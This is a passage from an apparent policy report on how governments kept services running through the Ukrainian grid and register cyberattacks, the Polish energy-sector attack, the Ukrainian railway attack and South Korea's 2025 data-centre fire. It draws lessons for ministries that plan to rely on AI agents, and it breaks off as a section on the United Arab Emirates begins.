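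### The later attacks on Ukraine

On 17 December 2016 attackers cut power at a single substation near Kyiv. *Industroyer*, a case summary from NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn (CCDCOE), says the blackout lasted just over an hour and the lost power equalled about a fifth of the city's consumption. This time malware known as Industroyer or Crashoverride opened the breakers itself at a preset time. The CCDCOE summary describes the attack as fully automated, while *Anatomy of an attack* (2019), a conference paper, uses the more cautious "semi-autonomously".

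The later attack caused a shorter blackout, but its software was a more serious development. In 2015, attackers had operated each company's control system separately by hand. The new software did not depend on one manufacturer's equipment, and attackers could have used it at several sites at once. Even then, Dragos expected outages to last hours or perhaps a few days, not weeks.

The software also contained a wiper, a program that destroys files, to slow recovery. Another part tried but failed to disable the protective relays, which detect dangerous currents and disconnect the line before they damage equipment. In a later reassessment, Dragos concluded that the blackout was only meant to prepare for this final step, which could have caused physical damage. If it had worked, crews hurrying to restore power by hand might have switched on lines that no longer had their normal protection.

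Two more attacks came in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion. In April Ukraine's computer emergency response team announced that it had stopped an attempt to cut power with an updated version of the 2016 software. In October attackers caused a blackout that coincided with missile strikes on infrastructure across Ukraine. *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023) reports that they probably opened a utility's breakers by misusing software already in its control system. Two days after the blackout, they ran data-wiping malware on the utility's office computers, according to Vumetric's *Sandworm hackers incapacitated Ukrainian power grid amid missile strike* (2023).

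The published accounts do not identify the utility or give the number of customers who lost power, so they add little about how well manual recovery worked. But missile strikes like these would limit manual recovery. A crew can close an intact breaker in minutes but cannot switch a destroyed transformer back on, and driving between substations is far more dangerous during an air raid.

### Poland, December 2025

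On 29 December 2025, during frost and snowstorms, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, two plants that produce both heat and electricity, and a manufacturing company. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, describes the damage to control equipment at the substations that connect the farms to the grid. Grid operators lost remote control of the farms, but the farms kept generating. Ukrainian customers would similarly have kept their power in 2015 if the attackers there had only wiped the computers.

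The larger plant supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The attackers had been stealing information from its network for months, but when they launched a wiper, the plant's security software blocked it. CERT Polska concluded that the Polish grid would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped generating. This does not support a senior minister's statement at the time that the attacks had come "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. Losing heat in that weather was a greater danger than losing electricity.

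The smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, came closer to serious trouble. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, reports that the attackers stopped a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system. They also set new passwords on the controllers, the small industrial computers that run this machinery, so staff could not simply restart them. Maintenance was under way, and the plant first blamed a contractor's mistake. Investigators later established that it was an attack, but their analysis took more than three months.

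The operators could begin repairs without knowing the cause. They reset the controllers to their factory settings and reloaded saved copies of the control programs, starting at about 7:30 a.m., roughly half an hour after the machinery stopped. The outage was short and customers kept their heating, but resetting the controllers erased records that investigators could have used. The operators were fortunate that the attackers, who stayed in the network until about 10:10 a.m., did not undo their work.

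Recovery in Ukraine had depended on breakers that people could operate by hand, while the Polish plant's recovery depended on backups the attackers had not destroyed and staff who knew how to load them.

The route into the plant matters for governments that share systems between agencies. The attackers broke into a wind farm, crossed a private mobile network that a grid operator used to communicate with its sites, and reached a plant controller that still had its factory password. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* notes that the wind farm and the plant had no direct relationship apart from this network. The network's settings let any connected device contact any other, a configuration CERT Polska found to be common in Poland.

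Investigators disagreed about which Russian group was responsible. CERT Polska linked the January findings to a group associated with the Federal Security Service (FSB), while The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed the attack to a different group with moderate confidence. In a July 2026 statement, *Cyber / Russia* (EEAS), the European Union blamed the FSB's 16th Centre for sabotage in Poland, including at heat and power plants.

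### From breakers to benefits decisions

A breaker has two positions, and a crew switching it by hand can usually find out which one is correct. They also know almost at once whether they have succeeded, because the power comes back. An official deciding a benefits claim by hand needs the claimant's records, the current rules and enough training to apply them to an unusual case, and a wrong decision is harder to notice than a power cut. If the attack has also disabled the registers, the official may have no reliable records at all. Losing records is a different kind of problem from losing a control screen, as Ukraine's registry services found when an attack in December 2024 forced them back to paper.

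A power grid also keeps supplying electricity when its control system stops, as long as nobody changes the position of the breakers. Some government services are similar. A driving licence stays valid while the licensing office is closed, and an agency could repeat last month's benefit payments if it had a safe copy of the payment list and a working connection to the banks. But new claims, changes of circumstance and appeals need fresh decisions.

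These decisions also pile up during an outage. A benefits office still owes an answer to everyone who applied, whereas the Ukrainian utilities did not have to make up the electricity that customers missed on 23 December. If an AI system normally decides 1,000 claims a day and staff can decide 200 by hand, a ten-day outage leaves 8,000 people waiting. Clearing that backlog by hand would take another 40 days, even if nobody else applied.

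In 2015, 2016 and 2025, the attackers tried to disable what the defenders would need for repairs. This tactic is more directly relevant to a ministry, which has similar weak points in its backups, staff logins and telephone lines. A fallback plan that relies on an online staff directory, or on forms stored on the same network as the AI system, could fail in the same attack.

The grid cases also suggest that a manual fallback needs suitable equipment and people with practice using it. The Ukrainian crews needed breakers that could be operated by hand and the skill to operate them safely. A government office would similarly need an offline copy of its records and a lawful way to issue decisions without the main system. Officials would need to have used both before an emergency, and they may lose the skill if AI handles every routine case.

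CISA advises operators to assume in their contingency plans that the control system is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process", not just unavailable. A ministry that uses AI agents would therefore need to be able to cut off an agent's access to registers and payments quickly, and to work without the agent. E-ISAC also recommends limiting each control-room workstation to the breakers in its own area, so that an intruder who takes over one workstation cannot switch off the whole network. A ministry could similarly restrict each AI agent to one region or one type of claim.

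## Ukraine's state registers: data moved abroad in 2022 and the attack of December 2024

In the weeks around Russia's full-scale invasion of February 2022, Ukraine copied much of its government data to cloud providers abroad to protect it from missiles. In December 2024, attackers broke into the Justice Ministry's registers over the network. The ministry took about 60 registers offline, and the last critical ones were back online after 32 days. AI had no known part in the failure, but AI-run services would depend on registers like these.

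### Moving the data abroad

Ukrainian law barred government bodies from keeping data with commercial cloud providers until parliament lifted the ban on 17 February 2022, a week before the invasion. At that point the government still ran entirely on servers in its own buildings, according to Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (2022). In March the cabinet let state and local bodies place their systems in clouds abroad, and parliament authorised backup copies of registers outside the country. Agencies could keep these copies in Ukrainian embassies or in a foreign cloud, but only during martial law and for six months afterwards, according to Transparency International Ukraine's *Backup copies of public registers are allowed to be located abroad*.

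On 24 February, the day of the invasion, staff of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, met Ukrainian officials at the embassy in London. They listed the systems to save first, including the population register and the tax and education records, The Stack reports. Three rugged storage devices travelled from Dublin to Poland and on into Ukraine that weekend. Each could hold up to 80 terabytes, according to Nextgov's *Ukraine Tech Chief* (2022), so one trip could carry 240 at most, and the order of the list mattered. AWS eventually moved more than 10 petabytes, over forty times as much, from 42 government authorities, 24 universities and dozens of companies, according to Amazon's *Safeguarding Ukraine's data to preserve its present and build its future* (2022).

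Some of these moves included applications as well as data. PrivatBank, which Amazon describes as the country's largest private bank, moved 270 applications and 4 petabytes of client data in under 45 days, and its customers continued to bank online.

Microsoft helped to move many of the central government's most important systems to the cloud within ten weeks. It donated services worth $107 million to 20 ministries and more than 100 state agencies and state-owned companies. Russia aimed one of its early cruise missile attacks at a government data centre and used data-wiping malware against networks in government buildings. Microsoft considers the move one reason these attacks had limited effect. Mykhailo Fedorov, the digital minister, told an AWS conference that the company's decision had "saved the Ukrainian government and economy".

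Both companies sell cloud services, and Fedorov was thanking a donor, so their judgements are not neutral. Moving the data abroad still made sense, because a missile could no longer destroy the only copy of a register.

This was an emergency arrangement between a government and some companies. Ukraine could change its own law to let the data leave, but that law did not bind the countries where the servers stood, and no treaty of the kind that protects a data embassy covered the copies. Ukraine also relied on the companies' goodwill, because they provided much of the service free. The arrangement has still become more permanent. By February 2025 more than 100 registers and other systems were in the cloud, and a new government resolution let data stay abroad after the war, according to dev.ua's *The government supported a resolution on regulating cloud services* (2025).

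### The shutdown of 19 December 2024

A single state enterprise, National Information Systems (NAIS), ran the Justice Ministry's registers. On the morning of 19 December 2024 its network began to fail. The first public explanation was technical work. Late that evening the justice minister, Olha Stefanishyna, announced that Russia had carried out a cyberattack, and the next day about 60 registers were still offline, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine suffers largest cyberattack since 2022* (2024).

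The figure of 60 registers is a poor measure of the damage because it includes any that the attackers never touched. Komersant Ukrainian's *The Ministry of Justice reassured* (2024) reports that the ministry itself suspended all its registers to avoid further threats. *Russian Cyber Operations*, a report by Ukraine's state cybersecurity agency (SSSCIP) on the second half of 2024, counts 14 key registers that stopped working.

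Officials have explained little about how the attackers got in. The agency's head, Oleksandr Potii, said in April 2025 that the attackers had prepared in advance and spread malicious software. Oleksandr Fediyenko, a member of parliament who works on cybersecurity, said that someone had logged in from a top-level account. He suspected that the attackers had either used a deceptive email or bribed an employee. Both accounts could be true. The Security Service is mainly investigating whether a group linked to Russian military intelligence was responsible.

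A single operator, NAIS, had been running dozens of the state's registers before the attack. The ministry had it audited for the first time afterwards and parted ways with NAIS's head, according to recovery.win's *Українські держреєстри відновили після кібератаки росіян*. The Record's *Ukraine restores state registers after suspected Russian cyberattack* reports instead that the ministry ended its cooperation with the whole enterprise.

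### Services that depended on the registers

The failure spread well beyond the ministry because other bodies check facts in its registers. According to SSSCIP, border officials could not verify travel bans, so they delayed some travellers and turned others back. It also reports that customs officers had no access to data on companies and vehicle owners, which held up shipments, and that passport offices could not confirm applicants' personal details.

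The clearest case is Diia, the app and website through which Ukrainians use many public services. Diia stores no personal data and fetches what it needs from the registers each time somebody opens a service. The attackers did not damage Diia, and its operators disconnected it from the registers as soon as they detected the attack. Even so, 27 of its services stopped, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *Diia restores 4 more services after cyberattack on registries* (2025). The stopped services included company registration, online marriage, the re-registration of cars, several child benefits and claims for homes damaged in the war.

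This design helps in an attack, because Diia holds little personal data to steal and its operators can cut it off quickly. But the app can do very little without the state registers. An AI agent that handled housing benefit would have the same limitation, even if its own model was undamaged.

Such an agent would also need a rule for what to do when a lookup fails. A border guard who cannot check for a travel ban can telephone a superior or use judgement, but software does whatever its designers chose beforehand. Refusing claims would leave people with valid ones without money, approving them would give fraudsters a reason to wait for the next outage, and holding them would add to the backlog.

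Systems with their own data did better. The Defence Ministry's registers kept working, although its app stopped taking new requests to defer military service and people waited longer for documents. *A number of services at the Administrative Service Centers are temporarily unavailable*, a notice from Chuhuiv hromada, a local council in eastern Ukraine, reports that the register of damaged and destroyed property could also run on its own. Commissions therefore kept handling existing claims from sole owners of destroyed homes, but they could not take new claims, which needed the registers that were down. This gives some support to Perrow's preference for modular systems, though a module helps only with the part of a task that it can finish by itself.

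### How the registers came back

Officials first expected full recovery to take about two weeks. It took more than twice as long, and the ministry brought the registers back in stages.

| Date | What came back | Days since the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2024 | Powers of attorney, inheritance cases and special notarial forms | 11 |
| 4 January 2025 | Births, marriages, deaths and other civil records | 16 |
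| 9 January 2025 | Companies, sole traders and public organisations | 21 |
| 20 January 2025 | The remaining critical registers, including real estate | 32 |

Some registers were still not fully available after the announcement on 20 January. Notaries and registrars had no access to the real estate register because staff were updating its data, and the law firm Baker McKenzie, in its client note *Ukraine* (2025), expected them to wait another couple of days. The register of legal acts stayed offline for security checks, with no date set for its return, according to Ukrinform's *Ministry of Justice explains why registry of legal acts not operational* (2025).

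Property was the worst affected. Baker McKenzie writes that without the register it was impossible to buy, sell or take a long lease on real estate, so most transactions in the country were on hold for a month. This can also happen in a country at peace. In January 2025 Slovakia's land registry shut down its systems and closed its offices after a cyberattack, and The Record cites local reports that construction stopped across the country.

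### Paper records and late entries

Civil registry offices went back to paper and continued to register births, deaths, marriages and divorces. People applied on printed forms that existing rules already provided for. Anyone who wanted to use their certificate abroad would later need a new one. Stefanishyna said that offices would process social benefits based on people's applications and review them once the registers were working again.

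Notaries also worked on paper, but only where they did not have to check anything in a register. They could draw up or cancel a will, for example, because the person making it was sitting in front of them. They could not handle the sale of a flat this way, because a notary has to confirm that the seller owns it and that no bank or court has a claim on it, and that information was in the register that had stopped working.

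On 20 December the cabinet also suspended the legal deadlines for administrative proceedings and public services that relied on the ministry's registers. They would resume on the first working day after the ministry announced that access was back. Without the suspension, officials would have broken the law each day by missing deadlines they had no means of meeting. The cabinet acted within about a day of the attack, which is much easier for a government that has practised emergency rule for nearly three years.

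When the three notarial registers came back online, notaries had five working days to enter all the acts they had recorded on paper during the outage, according to *Ukraine recovers key notarial registers affected by Russian cyberattack* (Kryzhnyi, 2024). On 20 January, state and private enforcement officers, who carry out court judgments, were still entering records from the weeks when the registers were being restored.

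Late entry can turn an availability failure into an integrity failure. Suppose a woman in Lviv cancels her brother's power of attorney on paper on 23 December. On 27 December he shows the old document to a notary in Odesa, who cannot see the cancellation and accepts it. Both notaries have followed the rules, and the conflict appears only when they enter their papers in January. No public figures show how often this happened. Baker McKenzie advised owners to check that their entries were present and correct and to have their title documents ready in case they were not, which works only for people who still have documents outside the register.

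### Rival claims about the backups

XakNet Team, a Russian group that presents itself as volunteer hackers, claimed on Telegram that it had copied more than a billion rows of data and then deleted everything, including backups on a server in Poland. The ministry maintained throughout that it had lost nothing. The Kyiv Independent's *Full restoration of state registries expected within weeks* (2024) reports that a deputy minister called this a preliminary estimate and said the ministry had backup copies. Ukrinform's *State registers fully restored following cyberattack, Ukrainian data remain intact* (2025) reports that Stefanishyna said in January, without qualification, that the registers had lost no data.

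The return of the registers is good evidence that at least one usable and nearly complete copy survived. It does not disprove the claim about Poland, since the attackers may have wiped one copy and missed another. It is also not publicly known which copies the ministry used, or whether the 2022 transfers helped. The kind of attack XakNet described is possible. *Огляд національної системи кібербезпеки України 2025*, an official review by the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, reports that in 2025 attackers permanently destroyed data at a Ukrainian bank and damaged all its backups by overwriting files with the letters "zov".

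Later official advice suggests that the backups had been a weak point but does not confirm it. Asked in 2026 what Estonia could learn from the attack, Potii said in an interview in the Estonian Information System Authority's *Head of SSSCIP* that agencies must store backups in an environment isolated from the systems in daily use. Earlier, in April 2025, Ukraine's top cybersecurity officials decided that state bodies must also keep backups inside the country, though not only there. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Cyberattack on the Ministry of Justice and «Ukrzaliznytsia», Ukraine’s Digital Sovereignty* (2025) records that decision and discusses the country's dependence on foreign technology.

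The two rules protect against different dangers. Keeping a copy far away protected it from the missiles of 2022, but it doesn't protect against an intruder with an administrator's password if that password also opens the backup in Poland. A state in Ukraine's position needs some copies far away and some that nobody can reach from the working network, and a single copy abroad may still be reachable from that network.

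A backup cannot undo the theft of data. Officials denied that any data had leaked, although the Security Service's acting head of cybersecurity would not rule it out at first. Denys Maliuska, a former justice minister, pointed out that the civil register records who was adopted, information that the law strictly protects.

### The railway attack of March 2025

Three months later attackers hit Ukrzaliznytsia, the state railway, with a different result. On 23 March 2025 its website, app and online ticket sales failed, but the trains kept running. SSSCIP's *Russian Cyber Operations* (2025) attributes the attack to Sandworm, the group behind the grid attacks, and reports that the malware was unique and tailored to the company's infrastructure. Reuters' *Ukraine state railway says online services partially restored after cyber attack* (2025) reports that the attack also affected freight systems.

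Passengers queued for paper tickets, and the day after the attack Kyiv's station had 18 ticket windows open instead of the usual 8, according to UNN's *Cyberattack on Ukrzaliznytsia*. The railway sold tickets only for the next two days to keep the queues manageable, and conductors sold them on board to people who had not managed to buy them beforehand. Passengers who had bought tickets earlier could show a PDF, a screenshot or a bank receipt. To get a refund, they emailed a scan or photo of the ticket to a Gmail address.

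Online sales came back after 89 hours, at first with only basic functions. Before the railway relied on its backups, government specialists checked them for vulnerabilities and for anything the attackers might have hidden there. The company announced full recovery on 8 May, 46 days after the attack, when its normal system of charging for transport resumed. Recovery took two weeks longer than it had for the critical registers, but the railway attack disrupted the public far less than the register attack because people could still travel every day.

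Part of the reason is that a train can move without a ticketing system, whereas a property sale consists largely of a change in a register. Luck or good design also helped the railway. 112.ua's *Ukrzaliznitsia made an encouraging statement after the cyberattack* reports that the main ticket-sales system withstood the attack. If so, the clerks were reaching a working system by another route. SSSCIP, however, says ticket sales switched to offline mode, so it is not clear how much the clerks did without the computers.

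Preparation also helped. The railway had suffered earlier attacks and had adopted procedures for operating during another one, according to *Ukraine’s State Railway Ukrzaliznytsia Hit by Major Cyberattack* (Khomenko, 2025). It also still had ticket windows and the people to staff them.

For other governments, the most important consideration may be how much harm a mistake would do. A conductor can accept a screenshot because a forged one costs the railway a fare, and two people with the same seat can sort it out between them. If a notary accepted a screenshot as proof of ownership, somebody could lose a home. Many benefit payments are more like the train ticket, because an office can pay based on an application and correct the amount later, much as Stefanishyna proposed. A ministry that hands such work to AI could decide in advance which payments staff may approve on limited evidence during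 an outage, and how to recover any made in error.

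## South Korea: the data-centre fire of September 2025

South Korea lost several hundred government systems to a battery fire in a state data centre in Daejeon, nine months after attackers stopped Ukraine's registers. Staff took 35 days to restore all the most critical systems and 95 days to restore the rest. No AI system played a part, but AI services need data centres too. The disease-control agency kept working with an improvised replacement for its main system, and later checked how many cases it had missed.

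### How the fire started

The National Information Resources Service (NIRS) runs computer systems for ministries and local governments at sites in Daejeon, Gwangju and Daegu. *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected* (Lee, 2025) gives the total as 1,600 systems, more than a third of them in Daejeon.

Data centres keep large batteries to supply power when the mains fails. The Daejeon centre opened in 2005 with a separate battery room in the basement, according to the National AI Strategy Committee's plan for rebuilding government infrastructure, *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026). After 2012 NIRS placed batteries in the server rooms, and in 2014 it began to use lithium-ion ones. A fire at a private data centre in 2022, which disrupted the messaging app KakaoTalk, alerted NIRS to the danger. In 2025 it hired contractors to move the batteries back to the basement.

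The Board of Audit and Inspection, the state auditor, found that the contractors had illegally subcontracted the work to two firms that were not registered for electrical work (Financial News, *BAI*, 2026). The workers had cut the power to only one of eight battery racks, according to Herald Business. A fire broke out in a fifth-floor server room at about 8:15 p.m. on 26 September 2025. The auditors think sparks between two racks started it.

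NIRS made the fire worse. Its staff asked firefighters not to use water, for fear of damaging the network, and crews began spraying only at 11:13 p.m. NIRS had also turned away fire inspectors earlier because the server rooms were a security zone, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026).

As in Perrow's example of the Fermi reactor, the accident came from a measure that was meant to improve safety.

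### From one room to the whole centre

The fire destroyed the 96 systems in one server room. Staff switched off another 551 between 2:50 and 6:20 a.m. to protect them from heat, so about 85% of the systems that went down were undamaged. The systems belonged to many ministries but shared a building and its cooling, which made this a common-mode failure.

On 9 October the government raised its count of affected systems from 647 to 709, as The Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709* reports. For almost two weeks, officials did not have a full list of what they had to recover, because NIRS's own management system had gone down with the others and they could not count accurately until they had restored it.

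Of the original 647 systems, 436 served the public, according to The Korea Times' *Citizens brace for prolonged disruptions after blaze knocks out gov't data center*. One person had to postpone a moving contract because the main government portal, Government24, could not issue a copy of a residence record. Banks had trouble opening accounts by phone app because they relied on government systems to verify customers. Lee lists the system for 119 emergency calls among those that went offline.

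Some of the gaps were easy to fill. When visitors could not enter their Korean address in the online arrival form, immigration officers typed it in at the border until the service returned on 29 September, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Korea's E-Arrival Card System Fully Operational* (2025). Civil servants who had lost their email used private messaging apps.

### Why standby systems did not take over

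Standby arrangements differ greatly in speed and cost. In an active-active arrangement, two data centres run the service at the same time, so one can carry on if the other fails. In an active-standby arrangement, a second system stands by elsewhere until staff switch to it. Storage recovery is cheaper but copies only the data, so staff must rebuild the service on other servers before anyone can use it.

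NIRS had no active-active systems. The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) reports that 28 of the 647 systems had a standby server and another 19 had storage recovery. None of the 96 destroyed systems had a standby server. The auditors later found that 54 of the full 709 systems had some form of disaster recovery, and that only seven of those 54 had used it.

The burnt room was also part of a private cloud, in which many services share a pool of machines. The Asia Business Daily reports that a standby for such a room needs spare servers and a duplicate of the cloud environment. NIRS had set up server recovery for some systems but had not finished setting up cloud recovery.

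South Korea had been trying to build a backup centre in Gongju for 13 years. The building was ready in May 2023, but the 25.1 billion won budgeted for its equipment in 2024 went unspent, and the 2025 budget was only 1.6 billion won. In March 2024, an agency whose systems were hosted by the National Information Resources Service (NIRS) asked for disaster recovery for a top-grade system. NIRS replied that it could not build any until the government had settled its policy.

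South Korea had a clear warning in November 2023, when a network failure stopped government services across the country. The Asia Business Daily's *Went on Vacation Despite Knowing of Network Outage* reports that staff had missed an equipment alert for nearly seven hours because someone had turned off the alert window. After the fire, President Lee Jae-myung said he was surprised that the government still had no better backup, according to South China Morning Post's *South Korea faces digital firestorm after data centre blaze*.

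Most of the data survived. An interior ministry source said that 95 of the 96 destroyed systems had backups, according to BEST Magazine. But the auditors found that 237 of the 709 systems kept their original data and backup in the same server room. Even a good backup does not keep a service running, and NIRS staff said they lost a lot of time restoring data by hand and obtaining new equipment.

### The restoration curve

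South Korea graded its systems by importance and the number of people affected, with Grade 1 the most critical. The government's running totals come from Lee for 29 September and from The Asia Business Daily for later dates, in articles such as *309 National Information Resources Service Systems Restored After Fire* and *Full Restoration of National Information Resources Daejeon Center Systems Completed*.

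| Date | Days since the fire | All systems restored | Grade 1 systems restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September | 3 | 73 of 647 (11%) | 20 of 36 |
| 7 October | 11 | 25% of 647 | 22 |
| 15 October | 19 | 309 of 709 (44%) | 31 of 40 |
| 24 October | 28 | 481 of 709 (68%) | 34 of 40 |
| 31 October | 35 | 631 of 709 (89%) | 40 of 40 |
| 14 November | 49 | 696 of 709 (98%) | 40 of 40 |
| 30 December | 95 | 709 of 709 (100%) | 40 of 40 |

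More than half of the Grade 1 systems were back within three days, including Government24 and the post office's banking system, but staff restored only two more in the following eight days. The last two systems restored were both for disasters. A platform that gives the public real-time safety information returned on 30 October, and a portal for disaster managers returned the next morning, according to The Asia Business Daily's *All Top-Priority Systems Fully Restored*.

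The auditors blamed the delay partly on planning. NIRS's manual for 2025 set no recovery times by grade, and staff worked first on the most badly damaged rooms. Of the 58 systems the auditors considered most urgent, 12 took more than three weeks to restore. The grades still seem to have had some influence on the recovery. By 24 October, 85% of Grade 1 systems were working but only 62% of those in Grade 4, the lowest, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Restoration Rate of Government Network Systems Reaches 67.8%... 'Munseo24' Service Resumes*.

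NIRS estimated the damage at 59.7 billion won. An analysis for the auditors put it at 351.1 billion won (about $260 million), mostly from lost data, lost working time and inconvenience to the public. These losses are hard to value, but leaving them out would make almost any backup look too expensive.

### The loss of G-Drive

G-Drive, an online store for civil servants' work files, was the only destroyed system without a backup. The fire destroyed all 858 terabytes of its data. The government had advised staff since 2018 to save their documents there instead of on their own computers, according to *South Korea* (2025), a reposted news report.

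Reports differ on how many people lost files because they count different groups. ROK Drop's *South Korean Government Confirms Their 750,000 Workers Lost All Their Cloud Based* quotes a news report that refers to "the nation's 750,000 civil servants", which is the whole civil service. About 191,000 of them, in 74 agencies, had G-Drive accounts. The best estimate of how many people lost files is 125,000, which is the number who used the drive according to The Asia Business Daily's *We Will Accelerate Recovery*.

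The ministry said G-Drive had no backup because it was large, low-performance storage. Size is a weak reason, since Amazon's cloud business moved more than 10 petabytes out of Ukraine during the war, nearly 12 times as much data as G-Drive held.

Approved documents and reports were also stored in a separate system, Onnara, and officials believe those survived. The fire therefore mainly destroyed drafts, notes and other working files, which officials may need to take over a case by hand. The Ministry of Personnel Management had reportedly kept all its work on G-Drive.

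In October the head of NIRS said that the only other significant loss was data from the day of the fire. The auditors later found that NIRS had also left the National Fire Agency's big-data store out of its backups, and that this data was permanently lost.

### How disease reporting continued

The fire also stopped the Infectious Disease Information System, through which doctors and laboratories report cases to the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency. The system stayed down for 32 days, until 28 October. A standby system covering several regions was under development but not yet fully working.

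South Korea sorts infectious diseases into four classes by urgency, and the agency used them to decide how to replace the system.

| Class | Normal deadline | Replacement during the outage |
|---|---|---|
| 1, such as Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) | Immediately | Telephone hotline |
| 2 and 3, such as measles and hepatitis | 24 hours | Web form |
| 4, such as influenza, reported by selected clinics | 7 days | Spreadsheet uploaded through a web form |

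Within hours the agency had turned the 1339 hotline, which normally takes questions from the public, into an emergency reporting line. The agency could not have handled every Class 2 and 3 case by phone or fax, so within a day it built a form with Naver Forms, a commercial online tool. Doctors phoned or faxed their local health centre, where staff entered the case on a computer or phone. The entries went into a central spreadsheet, which analysts checked for duplicates and errors. Regional offices telephoned to verify cases when necessary. For Class 4 diseases, the agency sent clinics standard Excel files, which they returned through Google Forms. It published its weekly reports on these diseases without interruption.

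Once the old system was back, health centres had until 18 November to enter the official notifications from the outage. Agency staff then compared the totals for 21 diseases in Classes 2 and 3, and published the results in June 2026.

| Disease | Web form | Restored system |
|---|---|---|
| Chickenpox | 1,663 | 1,772 |
| Scarlet fever | 809 | 810 |
| Mumps | 506 | 503 |
| Hepatitis C | 350 | 401 |
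| *E. coli* infection (enterohaemorrhagic) | 111 | 105 |
| Measles | 34 | 35 |
| All 21 diseases | 3,913 | 4,098 |

The form's total was 95% of the official one. Chickenpox and hepatitis C account for most of the gap, probably because laboratories confirmed some cases later. The correlation between the two sets of totals was 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The 95% figure is more useful, because the correlation would have been 1 even if the form had captured exactly half the cases of every disease. However, duplicates could partly offset missed cases in the form's total.

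The comparison uses only totals for the whole period, so it could not detect a week's delay or a region that stopped reporting. The agency had no formal measure of how quickly it responded to cases or whether the outage harmed anyone's health. The agency did not test how complete the Class 1 reports were, although those were the most urgent. A case that a doctor never reported could be missing from both sets of totals.

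Even so, this is good evidence that a prepared agency can replace a national system with simple tools in a day. The agency already had a 24-hour emergency centre, and doctors already had a duty to report. It asked only for basics such as the disease, the age range and the number of cases, with no names. That is enough to count infections, but a benefits office needs to know who each claimant is before it can pay them. Doctors also still made the diagnoses. If an AI system had been making them, the agency would have needed a substitute for its diagnoses as well as for the reporting channel.

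The web forms worked because Naver and Google were still running. In a wider outage that also took down the internet or commercial cloud services, the agency would have had only phone and fax, which it had already judged inadequate for most cases. Private data centres can fail in the same way, as one did in 2022 when a fire stopped KakaoTalk.

### What the government changed

The National AI Strategy Committee's plan of February 2026 replaces the old grades with new ones that take account of how many people use a system, what else depends on it, how much harm a stoppage would do and whether the work can be done another way.

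| New grade | Example | Target recovery time | Standby |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, national core | Resident register | Within 1 hour | Active-active |
| A2, essential to the public | Infectious Disease Information System | 3 to 12 hours | Active-standby |
| A3, important to administration | Onnara document system | 1 to 5 days | Storage recovery |
| A4, general | Agency websites | None | Backup kept off site |

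The disease system that took 32 days to return would therefore have to be back within 12 hours. The government also has to choose which systems get the fastest standby, because it is expensive. For 2026 the plan allots 212 billion won to 13 active-active systems and 94 billion won to storage recovery for 121 others, so each active-active system gets roughly 20 times as much.

In August the government put 73 systems in the top grade, including Government24, the resident register and the police emergency line, according to *공공 정보시스템 1만5000여개 등급 전면 개편…정부24 등 73개 '국가핵심' 지정* (Kim Ji-na, 2026). It also tightened the rules on separating batteries from servers, and plans to close the Daejeon centre by 2030. Agencies with a disaster-recovery system must run a realistic drill at least once a year. The plan cites the state nuclear power company as a model because it tests its recovery by cutting power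 to its headquarters without warning.

The government plans to move unclassified data to private clouds by default. This will spread systems over more buildings, and the government hopes it will also make way for public services built around AI. But it will make the state more dependent on suppliers, and the task force behind the plan included executives of Naver Cloud, KT Cloud and NHN Cloud, which sell cloud services.

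A year after the fire, the interior ministry repeated the one-hour recovery target for the most important systems (Choi, 2026, *공공정보시스템 1시간내 복구...국정자원 대전센터 폐쇄*). Much of the work had not begun. The police still had no disaster-recovery system for 20 of their 25 important systems, often for lack of money (Kim Ye-ji, 2026, *'국정자원 화재 잊었나'...경찰 25개 정보시스템 중 20개 재해복구 미구축*). One of the 20, the A1 system for traffic policing, is due to get one by December 2030.

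### What an attacker could have achieved

An attacker might have caused most of this outage without damaging any servers. Staff shut down 551 systems because of the heat, so sabotaging the cooling could have had a similar effect. Getting into the centre may not have been hard either. It refused entry to fire inspectors, but when it was told that outside workers were coming, it did not check who employed them.

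The fire came just before Chuseok, one of the country's main holidays, and delayed the post and public services. An attacker could choose a worse time, such as an epidemic or a military crisis, when losing the disease or disaster systems for a month would matter far more.

The fire left most of the backups intact. An intruder could have deleted them before starting the outage, including any in Gongju that were reachable over the network. Even undamaged servers would have taken longer to recover, because staff would have had to make sure that nobody had tampered with them, whereas after the fire they could clean off the dust and switch them back on.

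The new standby systems offer only partial protection against cyberattacks. Hwang Seok-jin, a professor of information security at Dongguk University, told Kim Ye-ji that disaster recovery matters in ransomware and other large cyberattacks as well as in fires. A standby helps in an attack if the attack reaches only one site and the standby has not copied encrypted files or false entries from it. The committee's plan calls for separate backups even where a standby exists, and these may matter more than the standby in an attack.

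Burning down one data centre would by itself have given an attacker little power to coerce the government, because the attacker could not offer to reverse the damage. Threatening the remaining sites would have given the attacker more. Gwangju and Daegu kept running in 2025, and NIRS used the Daegu site to rebuild 16 of the lost systems. An attacker who could reach all three sites could have threatened both the services that still worked and the site where the government meant to restore the others.

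## The United Arab Emirates: AI agents for half of government, and drone strikes on cloud data centres

In South Korea an accident disabled one of the government's three data-centre sites, and the other two kept running. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones knocked out two of the three groups of data centres that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Seven weeks later the UAE's federal government announced that it would move half of its sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years. The strikes came before the agents, so they are evidence only by analogy, and only about data centres. But the analogy is close, because the same country now plans to depend on data centres much more.

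### What counts towards the half

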